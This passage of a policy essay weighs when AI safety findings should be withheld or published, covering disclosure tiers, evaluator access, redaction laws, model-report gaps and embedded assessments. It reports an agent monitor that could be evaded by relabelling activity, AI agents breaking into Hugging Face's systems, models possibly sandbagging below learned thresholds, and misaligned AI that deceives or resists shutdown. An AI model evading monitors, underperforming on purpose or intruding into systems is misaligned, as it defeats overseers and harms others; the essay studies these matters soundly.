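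If a developer withholds prompts only when a study's results are alarming, the missing prompts reveal which results those were. Treating every study the same way avoids this, but it conflicts with the case for more openness about claims that a model can't do something. Withholding every prompt denies outsiders the detail they need to check whether a reassuring result came from weak elicitation, while publishing every prompt may release the few that are dangerous. Sending every prompt to an independent reviewer is safer, provided that a statement is published after every study, because statements that appeared only after alarming results would reveal as much as the missing prompts.

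The developer could also publish the main result of every study. Readers would then learn nothing more about the size of an effect from a missing prompt, so the developer could publish the methods behind reassuring results and be more careful with the others. The Forum's suggestion of publishing at least an overall risk level would achieve part of this. Publishing every main result would not work while one is itself too dangerous to reveal, for example because a model already in use has an unfixed weakness. To handle such cases, the developer could delay publication of every study by the same length of time, but users would then wait longer for harmless results too.

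If a developer normally names the branch of biology it tested but leaves it out once, readers may work out the missing branch from its earlier reports, even if the developer still publishes the main result. Developers should therefore decide how precisely to describe the subject before they see the results. An exception may still be necessary when a test produces an unexpected result, but frequent exceptions would again give readers clues about what was left out.

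### Proposals from 2026

More recent proposals would let outsiders see restricted material or at least learn that it exists. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a four-level disclosure ladder that a research team could apply separately to different parts of its work.

At level L0, the team gives the public its code, methods, overall results and any data it can legally share. At L1, the team publishes its work without sensitive prompts, details of attacks or the trained model, and records why it left them out. At L2, it gives sensitive material to vetted outsiders who want to repeat the study or look for flaws. At L3, it announces that the material exists, explains why it is withholding it, and releases it when the risk has fallen or better protections are available.

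L2 limits who can read the material and L3 delays its release, so the levels do not form a simple scale from open to secret. A team could give a prompt to vetted researchers now and to everyone next year. The levels cover both safety and commercial secrets, so the team needs to record which reason applies. A public log would show the level of restriction, the kinds of material withheld and the date of the next review, so outsiders would know what to ask for. But if the log listed only alarming cases, an entry would reveal that the results were alarming, just as a missing prompt would.

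Under the proposal, claims also need more evidence when more depends on them. Early, speculative work has few obligations beyond labelling guesses clearly and recording uncertainties. A claim used to justify releasing a model should normally meet the full set of requirements. The strictest demands would therefore fall on developers that cite their own reassuring tests as a reason for release, which is the case where outside checking is most valuable.

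Independent checks of AI safety research appear to be rare. In a pilot for the proposal, a single reviewer examined ten AI safety papers and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, but the result supports giving vetted researchers access to material withheld from the public.

Outsiders may need access to the model as well as to documents about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for evaluators, each adding to the one before it.

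| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about the developer's own tests | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, read its reasoning, switch off filters and use versions without safety training | Statements about the results, including any that conflict | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Train it further, change how it selects its words and see the probabilities behind them | Detailed methods | A large increase in capability |
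| AL3 | Inspect and alter its internal workings | Full reports and transcripts | A major advance, or a release decision that depends on the tests |

The levels divide trusted readers more finely than the Forum does. At AL1, an evaluator may have to rely on the developer's word. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is also called an attestation, but the attestation STREAM requires must come from an independent party. At AL3, the evaluator can read the developer's reports and form its own view.

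More access also creates more ways for information to leak. Full transcripts may contain details about pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. They believe developers could offer AL2 today without significant security risks. Their evidence on current practice comes from public reports, so they may have missed private arrangements.

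Evaluators also need time to use what they receive. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2, in line with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and longer at AL3. In 2025 two outside organisations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could satisfy a rule about sharing documents by giving an evaluator thousands of pages and a few days to read them, but the evaluator would have little chance of finding a mistake.

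Tiered sharing could also apply to *risk models*, which estimate how likely an AI system is to contribute to harm and how serious that harm would be. A risk model often breaks an attack into steps and estimates the chance of success at each one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that progress in the field will depend partly on "transparent and tiered disclosure".

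Such models contain much of the material that NIST treats as sensitive, including detailed scenarios and estimates for each one. But reviewers need to know where the estimates came from, because evidence on catastrophic misuse is scarce and small changes in the assumptions can greatly alter the result. Jackson and colleagues recommend testing how much the result depends on each assumption. Those tests could also help an attacker, since they may show which step matters most to improve.

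Some conclusions should be easier to share than the risk models behind them. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give different estimates of the expected damage but the same ranking of which protections would reduce it most. A developer could publish that ranking and its general method, and let vetted reviewers examine the model's individual steps and estimates. The ranking would still hint at where the developer thinks an attack could be stopped, so the developer would need to check it for attention hazards before release.

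## Who decides to withhold, and how that decision can be checked

Someone has to decide what goes into each tier. NIST and the Frontier Model Forum mostly leave this to the developer, and outside readers cannot easily tell whether the developer withheld a passage because it was dangerous, commercially valuable or embarrassing.

### The case for withholding by default

Under a precautionary default, a publisher withholds doubtful material until someone shows that it is safe enough to release. The main argument for this default is that publication can't be undone. A publisher can still release a withheld prompt next year, but by then readers will have copied a published one and developers may have trained models on it. If better evidence is likely to arrive soon, waiting lets the publisher keep both options open.

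Waiting to publish guidance can also cause irreversible harm. If a small company releases a chatbot with a weak filter because nobody told it about a known attack, publishing the guidance later does not help the people the chatbot has already harmed.

A second argument is that the decision should depend on the size of the possible harm. Publishers can learn by trial and error when mistakes are small, but not when one mistake could start a pandemic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* applies this reasoning to safety claims. By the same reasoning, a publisher should want much more evidence before releasing a detailed route to biological harm than before releasing a prompt that makes a chatbot swear. Severity cannot be the only test, though, because someone can imagine a catastrophe starting from almost any fact about viruses.

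The third argument applies when many people hold the same information and any one of them can publish it. Even if everyone means well, whoever is most optimistic about publishing makes the decision for the whole group, and that person is more likely than the others to have underestimated the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

Suppose nine organisations discover the same way of getting dangerous answers from a model, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each organisation judges independently and has a 90% chance of reaching the right conclusion. The chance that all nine hold back is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39%, so there is a 61% chance that at least one publishes. If they agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance of publication would fall below 0.1%.

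Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some extent, for example by voting or by asking why others with the same information have kept quiet. Their silence is only weak evidence of danger, because they may have commercial reasons for it or may not have noticed the result.

The example depends on the nine organisations making their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed expert review, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote would help much less. The problem does not arise if only one organisation has the information.

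Giving every organisation a veto would create the opposite problem. If publication would do more good than harm, and each of the nine organisations has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 61% chance that at least one blocks it. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument for pooling judgements than for secrecy.

### What secrecy costs

The most direct harm of secrecy is that it delays defence, mainly for small developers. It also duplicates work, because two companies that cannot read about each other's failed safeguards may both work for months on the same idea. If they are testing for a dangerous capability, the second test also creates a second set of sensitive records to protect.

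In biosecurity, experienced people disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and newcomers find it especially hard to learn where the limit lies, because explaining it may mean describing the hazard. The safe course for them is to defer to a few senior people and work on the handful of projects that everyone already discusses openly. Some good ideas may therefore never be discussed, and the senior people's mistakes may go unchallenged.

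Secrecy can also make good advice hard to defend. Suppose an adviser wants a government to stockpile high-quality respirators for 80 million people. At $500 each, they would cost $40 billion, and the government would have to replace them every few years. Officials would reasonably ask what kind of outbreak would justify the expense and why cheaper masks would not be enough. If the adviser considers the answers too dangerous to share, officials must either accept the advice on trust or reject it.

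Organisations often leave results unpublished for reasons unrelated to hazards, such as the time it takes to write them up or worries about their reputations and their relationships with donors or customers. They can easily describe these reasons as caution about information hazards, especially if nobody can check, which makes secrecy particularly convenient for an organisation whose evidence is weak.

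### Three model reports compared with STREAM

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues checked three model reports against STREAM, the standard for describing chemical and biological tests. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released between April and June 2025, because these were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their main models, or too little about these tests to compare.

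For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers judged separately whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then discussed the judgements and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which is probably why the results include only 23.

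Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report for at least one benchmark, another eight were only partly met, and the remaining seven were not met by any report. Individual reports did much worse than these combined totals suggest. The best-described benchmark in each report met, at least partly, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

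Reed and colleagues highlight three of the seven criteria that no report met: an example question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The table compares these omissions with two found in only some reports.

| Missing information | Could a hazard explain the omission? | Other possible reasons | What the developer could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
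| Example question | Partly | Future models might train on it | One question without the dangerous details |
| Full elicitation details | Partly | Commercial value | Ordinary settings, with the rest checked by an outsider |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Hardly | Wish to keep discretion | A set of results that would have raised concern |
| Scores of human experts | Hardly, if they are already public | Oversight, or an unflattering comparison | The published scores |
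| Margin of error | Hardly | Oversight, or too few test runs | The range |

The example questions are the most plausible hazard. Anthropic's report describes a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons, some on the steps for turning an agent into a weapon. Publishing one of those questions unchanged could be dangerous, but without an example, readers cannot tell whether the questions ask for isolated facts or complicated planning. OpenAI had already published a redacted question in a 2024 study, so a safer option existed. The decision to withhold elicitation details is harder to judge because the same details can help both attackers and competitors.

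The third omission is hard to explain as a response to an information hazard. A developer could say that it would have assigned a higher risk level if the model had beaten experts on four of its six tests, without telling an attacker anything about how to make a weapon. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not say how different results would combine to change its overall conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, and ask only for an indication of what would cause concern.

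Publishing thresholds has one conceivable hazard, which is that a future model could learn them from its training data and deliberately score below them. This would justify keeping the thresholds secret until testing is over, but not leaving them out of the report afterwards.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Without human scores, a reader of the original report could see that the model had improved but not that it was performing at about the level of experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published research, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three, though one comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the test. Publishing expert scores is unlikely to have been dangerous, since OpenAI and Anthropic had done so for a version of the same virology test.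 Google DeepMind had given margins of error for its virology results, which the other two had left out.

The comparison shows that hazards cannot account for many of the gaps, but it does not establish that any company used safety as an excuse. STREAM did not exist when the reports came out, so their authors may not have thought of some of the criteria. Reed and colleagues had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the companies by their own standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently.

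The evidence is also old for this field. Reed and colleagues called for the same analysis of newer models, but no one seems to have published one for models released in 2026. In 2025, they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting the results of AI tests, would make some omissions easier to notice. It asks developers to explain their policy on information hazards, any legal or strategic limits on publication, and how they handle tests with unreported results. It also suggests publishing a *hash* of a confidential test plan, which is a short code computed from the document that changes if the document is altered even slightly. A developer could publish a hash of its thresholds before testing and reveal them later, so that readers could confirm it had not changed them.

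A hash shows only that a document has not changed. The developer may still have chosen the thresholds badly. A dishonest developer could also prepare ten sets, publish a hash of each, and later reveal the set that suits the result. Limiting each study to one registered plan would prevent this, but someone would have to keep the register.

### What developers' policies promise

Developers could also settle in advance what they will withhold and who will decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how developers manage risk, scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best of the 12 policies on each criterion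 would have scored 54%.

One criterion was whether the company promised to let outside evaluators report independently and not to suppress their findings. All 12 companies scored zero on it. Their scores for sharing test results in general ranged from 0% to 77%.

Company policies were often unclear about who would make the decisions. Google DeepMind's earlier policy named three internal councils, but the next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function". In its February 2025 policy, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may" give approved testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications.

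Microsoft promised in its policy to publish information about a model's capabilities and risks "with care taken to minimize information hazards". Readers can check a promise like that only against criteria set in advance, because otherwise almost any omission could count as care. A useful rule might require the company to remove laboratory steps and working jailbreaks but forbid it from removing overall scores, margins of error or the number of questions. The rule should also name the person who approves exceptions.

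Stelling and colleagues assessed the companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and a company with a vague policy may behave better than one with a precise policy. The review discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its policy. Some of the policies have since changed.

### What the law lets developers withhold

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million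 for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

Developers must give a reason for a redaction, which makes it easier to challenge, and must keep the original, which investigators can examine. But the law treats trade secrets and public safety as equally valid reasons, so a developer can lawfully withhold its elicitation methods because they are valuable, even if they pose no danger.

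New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 let developers redact information for reasons including public safety, trade secrets and privacy, but state officials could ask for a version without most of the redactions. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so summaries of the original bill are a poor guide to what developers may redact in 2027.

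The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on a regulator. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those whose models pose systemic risks then give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. They publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full document, but the public has to trust it to do so, because the code does not require developers to publish a reason for each removal.

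Illinois has gone further on outside checks. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

Rules on redaction cover only text that somebody wrote and then removed. A developer that never decided what result would change its conclusion, or that chose not to run a test, has no redaction to justify. Lawmakers who want this information have to require it directly, as STREAM does.

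### A committee with outside members

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a committee to review each decision to withhold research. It would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the work depended on confidential knowledge. But the committee would still need a named reviewer from outside the company for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Claims used to justify releasing a model would go to a permanent body that keeps minutes, much like the boards that approve medical research.

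The committee would have to answer five questions before approving a restriction:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
2. How plausible is the harm, and how severe would it be?
3. Would redaction, summarising or controlled access reduce the risk enough?
4. Which level of disclosure should apply?
5. When, or under what conditions, will the committee reconsider?

A missing answer would itself be a reason to refuse the restriction. The members would sign the entry in the proposal's public log. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the choice of members, or a failure to lift the restriction after the review date. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would have had no part in the original decision.

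Putting names on the decision should discourage careless reasoning, and the third question should stop a committee from withholding a whole study because of one dangerous prompt. A committee that applied these questions to the 2025 model reports would probably have approved redactions to Anthropic's private benchmark, but it would have had no grounds for omitting expert scores that anyone could look up.

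The committee meets only when somebody proposes a restriction, so it would never see a weak result that a researcher quietly left out. The lead researcher has a vote and may have the most to lose from publication. A safety reviewer who did not work on the study may still work for the same company, which would leave only one of the three members independent. Anyone challenging a restriction would have to argue about material they have not read.

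Committee members may also lean towards secrecy, because people could blame them by name if an attacker used something they had released, but are unlikely to trace a successful attack to guidance they withheld. The log could correct for this by also recording what defenders lose from each restriction, which the five questions do not cover.

Giving each organisation its own review committee would not remove the unilateralist's curse. If review reduced each organisation's chance of wrongly publishing from 10% to 2%, there would still be about a 17% chance that at least one of nine independent organisations did so. A shared committee would work better for material that several developers hold, but the developers would have to trust each other enough to show the committee that material.

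### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can look for omissions that nobody has reported. In an *embedded assessment*, a developer gives independent evaluators access to its internal systems, staff and documents similar to the access its own risk assessors have. The first took place at Anthropic in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. In July and August, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators.

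On its visit to Anthropic, METR found two monitoring problems that insiders had overlooked. One monitoring system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so an agent could avoid monitoring altogether by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. The other problem was a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day. METR described both problems in a public report, so even a security weakness does not have to stay secret permanently.

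Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what evaluators could publish about such an assessment.

| What evaluators publish | What readers learn | What readers could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | That the assessment took place, and any problem it found |
| A statement that it took place | The company, purpose and dates | Whether the evaluators found anything wrong |
| A summary | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Whether the evidence supports the findings |
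| A detailed report | Methods, evidence and reasoning as well | Redacted material, and anything the evaluators never saw |

A company may be more willing to host evaluators who publish less. However, saying only that evaluators visited may do more harm than saying nothing if customers treat the visit as a mark of approval. Companies can also bargain over what a summary includes. A company might press evaluators to omit a near miss because nobody was hurt, even if it revealed a serious weakness.

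Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the text and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed similar limits. Under his terms, a company could remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. These limits would be a real change from the policies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, if companies put them in their contracts.

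Assessments so far have had weaker terms. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report on its agents, except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. The evaluators did discuss how significant the redactions were. METR did not mark every place where it removed supporting context from its wider report, which included the findings from Anthropic.

Readers who are told whether a redaction affects the conclusions still don't know whether it was necessary. A company might remove a harmless but embarrassing paragraph that makes no difference to the overall finding. Evaluators could give the company's reason for each redaction, such as preventing misuse or protecting trade secrets, and say whether they agree with it. They have read the original, so they can judge the reason better than readers can.

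Some contracts might include an exit clause that would let the company block publication of the findings, as long as the public still learned the assessment's purpose and dates. Careful readers could guess that a blocked assessment had gone badly, but they could not learn what was wrong or whether anyone had fixed it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an exit clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let companies withhold the reports that the public most needs.

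Even a detailed, unredacted report can cover only what the evaluators saw. At OpenAI, they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Staff may also speak less freely when evaluators are present. Evaluators who hope to be invited back or hired by the company have a reason to soften their criticism. Charnock and colleagues suggest declaring conflicts of interest, changing evaluators between assessments, and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator can join the company. Few people are qualified, so strict rules could leave too few evaluators.

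A fixed format would give companies less room to negotiate over each report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that every evaluation end with a public statement containing required sections on what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. Developers and the businesses that use their models would each receive the confidential findings relevant to their own systems. This protects trade secrets, but a weakness caused by the interaction between their systems might be hard for either company to understand from its own findings alone.

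If a company blocks or ignores a serious finding, evaluators need somewhere else to take it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators go first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or another oversight body if the response is inadequate. In exceptional cases, they could send a largely unredacted report to a government agency, which could act on dangerous details without publishing them. Contracts should preserve evaluators' legal rights as whistleblowers. But while these assessments are voluntary, a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to host evaluators.

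## Who uses published guidance, and what the evidence shows

Anyone deciding what to withhold has to guess who will read a document and what they will do with it. There is fair evidence that companies know the main frameworks, much weaker evidence that the frameworks change what companies do, and almost no direct evidence about malicious readers. AI models also learn from published text during training, and a controlled experiment has measured one effect of this, though only in small models.

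### Companies that say they use a framework

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 36% of organisations named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible AI practices and 33% named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, compared with 60% for the EU's data protection law. The figures appear to come from a survey that the bank MUFG (2026) describes as joint work by McKinsey and Stanford with nearly 500 respondents.

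Other surveys give higher figures for NIST's framework. The *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, put the framework's use at 42% in the year NIST published it. *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), from IANS Research, a firm that advises security managers, put the share of organisations "aligning to" the framework at 61%.

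| Survey | What respondents said about NIST's framework | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP, 2023 | Their organisation uses it to manage AI risk | 42% |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | It influences their responsible AI practices | 33% |
| IANS Research, 2026 | Their organisation is aligning to it | 61% |

The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so these numbers are not evidence that use fell and then nearly doubled. The same problem affects simpler facts, such as whether an organisation has an AI policy. IANS Research found that 66% of organisations had a separate AI policy, while ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors, put formal AI policies at 38% in a poll of more than 3,400 people.

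"Aligning" is also a vague word that could mean a company has rebuilt its testing or that a manager has copied the framework's headings into a policy. Companies may have legal reasons to cite NIST, as they now do in Texas.

Measures of practice are less favourable. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scored about 500 organisations on how developed their AI governance was, using a four-level scale. Only about 30% reached level three or higher in strategy, governance and controls on AI agents. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, an organisation at level three has all the necessary practices in place. The average score was 2.3, up from 2 a year earlier. The scores rely on self-reporting, and the scale does not follow NIST's framework or the ISO standard, so the rise cannot be credited to either document.

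Schellman's *New Report* (2026) reports a wider gap. In a survey of 525 professionals in the United States, 74% said their organisation was ready for an audit of its AI, but by Schellman's measure only 27% were. Schellman sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001, so it benefits if companies believe they are unprepared.

A certificate is better evidence than a survey answer because an outside auditor has examined the company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) received certification for four AI services in November 2024, and it reports that the first follow-up audit a year later found no problems. This supports the claim that AWS manages those services as the standard requires, but it doesn't show what AWS changed to qualify or whether the services became safer.

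A decision that changed because of published guidance would be stronger evidence of its effect than counts of citations, policies and certificates, which do not capture such changes. For example, a hospital might cancel a chatbot purchase after following NIST's advice on testing, or a developer might delay a release to run a test it would otherwise have skipped.

Stanford HAI reports that organisations named a gap in knowledge as an obstacle most often (59%), ahead of budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). This gives some support to publishing detailed guidance, since a company that does not know how to run a test needs more than an instruction to run it. But some respondents may have meant that they lacked trained staff, which a longer document would not solve.

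### Whether STREAM has changed model reports

Model reports are a better place to look for changed practice because anyone can read them. The comparison by Reed and colleagues provides a baseline from before STREAM came out, but nobody seems to have repeated it. No developer appears to have said that it follows STREAM, although a mention deep in a 2026 system card could easily have been missed. It is therefore unknown whether STREAM has had any effect.

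*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, cites STREAM as a representative effort to standardise reports on dangerous capabilities. This is evidence that STREAM has reached researchers, but not that it has reached the staff who write model reports, who would have to change their practice.

Some reports already contain the kind of detail that STREAM asks for. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, summarises one such system card in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The card described the tools a model could use in its cyber tests, the number of private challenges and the size of the simulated networks. STREAM probably did not prompt this detail, because it covers only chemical and biological tests.

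Outside testers are also publishing details themselves. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that OpenAI's filters for biological risk were switched off during the tests, a detail STREAM asks developers to report. SecureBio could have influenced STREAM rather than the reverse, since Seth Donoughe, who worked on SecureBio's virology test, co-wrote STREAM. A strict reviewer scoring OpenAI would ignore SecureBio's report, because only the text of the model report counts. A repeat of the 2025 comparison should look at such companion reports too, or it could miss an improvement in what the public can learn.

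Reporting habits in academic papers seem to change slowly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate AI models. Of the 3,052 whose settings it could check in full text, only 36 (1.18%) disclosed every setting that applied to the main model, such as whether its reasoning mode was on. The share rose from 0.60% for papers from 2023 to 3.00% for those from 2026. Checklists already include questions about much of this, but evidently don't ensure that researchers disclose it. The one examined in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), for example, covers model settings, software versions and whether a result comes from a single run.

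The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing resources and effects after release, so the fall is weak evidence about how much they disclose about biology tests. It is still evidence against assuming that developers disclose more each year as guidance accumulates.

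Some subjects have no accepted standard to adopt. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

### What developers gain from sharing in private

The largest developers also exchange guidance and evidence that the public never sees. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. They may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as writing internal policies and improving tests.

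The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures, and that this has supported their efforts to make models safer. The Forum has also used the arrangement to develop resources on prompts that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* went further, claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

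Neither document names an improvement or gives a figure. The claim comes from the Forum, which runs the scheme on behalf of the companies that benefit from it, and no outsider appears to have checked it. The claim is plausible, because a company that receives a working jailbreak can test its own models with it the same day. But it is weak evidence that private sharing works as well as publication would, and it is no evidence about companies outside the group.

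The Forum could, without creating a hazard, publish how many jailbreaks members shared in a year, how many worked on another member's model, and how long the typical fix took. If 40 of 100 shared jailbreaks worked on another member's model and companies fixed 35 of them within a month, readers would have good reason to believe the scheme was useful. The Forum plans to bring in other AI companies, which would also make it possible to compare how quickly those companies fixed problems before and after joining.

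### Malicious readers

Court records and the threat reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish about people they catch misusing their models are obvious places to look for offenders who used safety guidance. The evidence here does not include a search of official casework or of the threat reports from 2025 and 2026, so the number of documented cases is unknown and may not be zero.

Even a thorough search could miss most cases of attackers using published guidance. A company can see what a user types into its model, but it usually cannot see what the user read beforehand. A threat report could link an attack to a guideline only if the attacker named the guideline, pasted part of it into the chat or copied something distinctive from it. Police who seize a computer might find the guideline on it, but that would not show that the guideline had helped the attacker. The closest precedent,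 al-Zawahiri's memo about public warnings, became known only because a looter sold the computer it was on.

Incident databases have similar gaps. The AI Incident Database, in which human editors record cases where AI caused harm or nearly did, added 362 incidents in 2025. Stanford HAI warns that the database favours English-language media and prominent cases. If somebody read an appendix on cyberattacks, tried an idea from it and failed, the attempt would be unlikely to appear.

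A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that offenders have not used safety guidance. Suppose they had used it in ten cases, and each case had a 5% chance of being publicly traced to the guidance. The chance that none of the ten would be traced is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

| Number of actual cases | 1% chance of tracing each | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
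| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | Below 0.01% |

Each figure in the table is the chance of seeing no known cases of misuse. If each case has a 5% chance of being traced, it would take 59 cases for the chance of seeing none to fall below 5%. A lack of known cases is therefore informative only if tracing is fairly likely or misuse is common.

If a publisher thinks it equally likely that there have been no cases or ten, and a complete search finds none, the publisher should raise the probability of no cases from 50% to about 63%. The search would take a great deal of work and change the estimate only modestly.

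The calculation also assumes that the cases stay hidden independently, which favors finding at least one. If investigators never record what offenders have read, all ten cases stay hidden. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they never record this, and that otherwise each case has a 10% chance of being traced. Each case's average chance of being traced is still 5%, but the chance of tracing none of them rises to about 67%.

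None of this is evidence that misuse is common. For now the judgement has to rest on indirect evidence, such as the studies of what beginners can do with AI models and the research on attacks after software flaws become public.

Even a traced case would leave open whether the offender could have succeeded without the guidance.

### Test questions in training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, so next year's models may learn from guidance published today. If the guidance includes test questions and answers, a model may memorize the answers and score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

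A small leak of test answers can noticeably raise a model's score. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions in a test without having memorised the answers, and has memorised the answers to a fifth of all the questions, chosen at random. It will score 40% plus a fifth of the remaining 60%, or 52%. An evaluator could mistake the extra 12 points for progress between one model and the next.

A leaked test of dangerous knowledge makes a model look more capable than it is, so the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. A leaked test of whether a model refuses harmful requests can make the model look safer than it is, which is one of MLCommons's reasons for keeping its jailbreak prompts private. Publishers should therefore guard tests of safeguards at least as carefully as tests of biology, even when the questions are harmless.

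Publishers can add a *canary string*, a long random marker that appears nowhere else, to every file containing the test. Developers who want to keep the test valid can search their training data for the marker and delete whatever contains it. An evaluator can also give a model the start of the marker. If the model produces the rest, it has almost certainly seen the marker in training.

The method works only if developers run the search, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they did because companies disclose little about their training data. Someone who copies the questions into a blog post may leave out the marker, and the filter will miss a translated or reworded question. The evaluator's check can also mislead, since a model may have learned the marker from a web page that discussed it without including the test.

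Keeping the questions private avoids these problems but requires trust in whoever holds them. SecureBio forbids companies to train on its tests and gives them only overall scores, so they cannot see which tasks to improve on. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example question risks much less contamination than publishing the whole test. In a test of 200 questions, one leaked answer can raise the score by at most half a percentage point, which is a small distortion compared with the benefit of letting readers see what the test is like.

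### Whether text about misaligned AI makes models worse

Training text may also affect how a model behaves. AI safety documents often describe *misaligned* AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Some researchers worry that a model trained on many such descriptions will learn that AI assistants act this way. They call the result *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

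For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the main training data. For the other two, they added about 1% of artificial documents in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems chose badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

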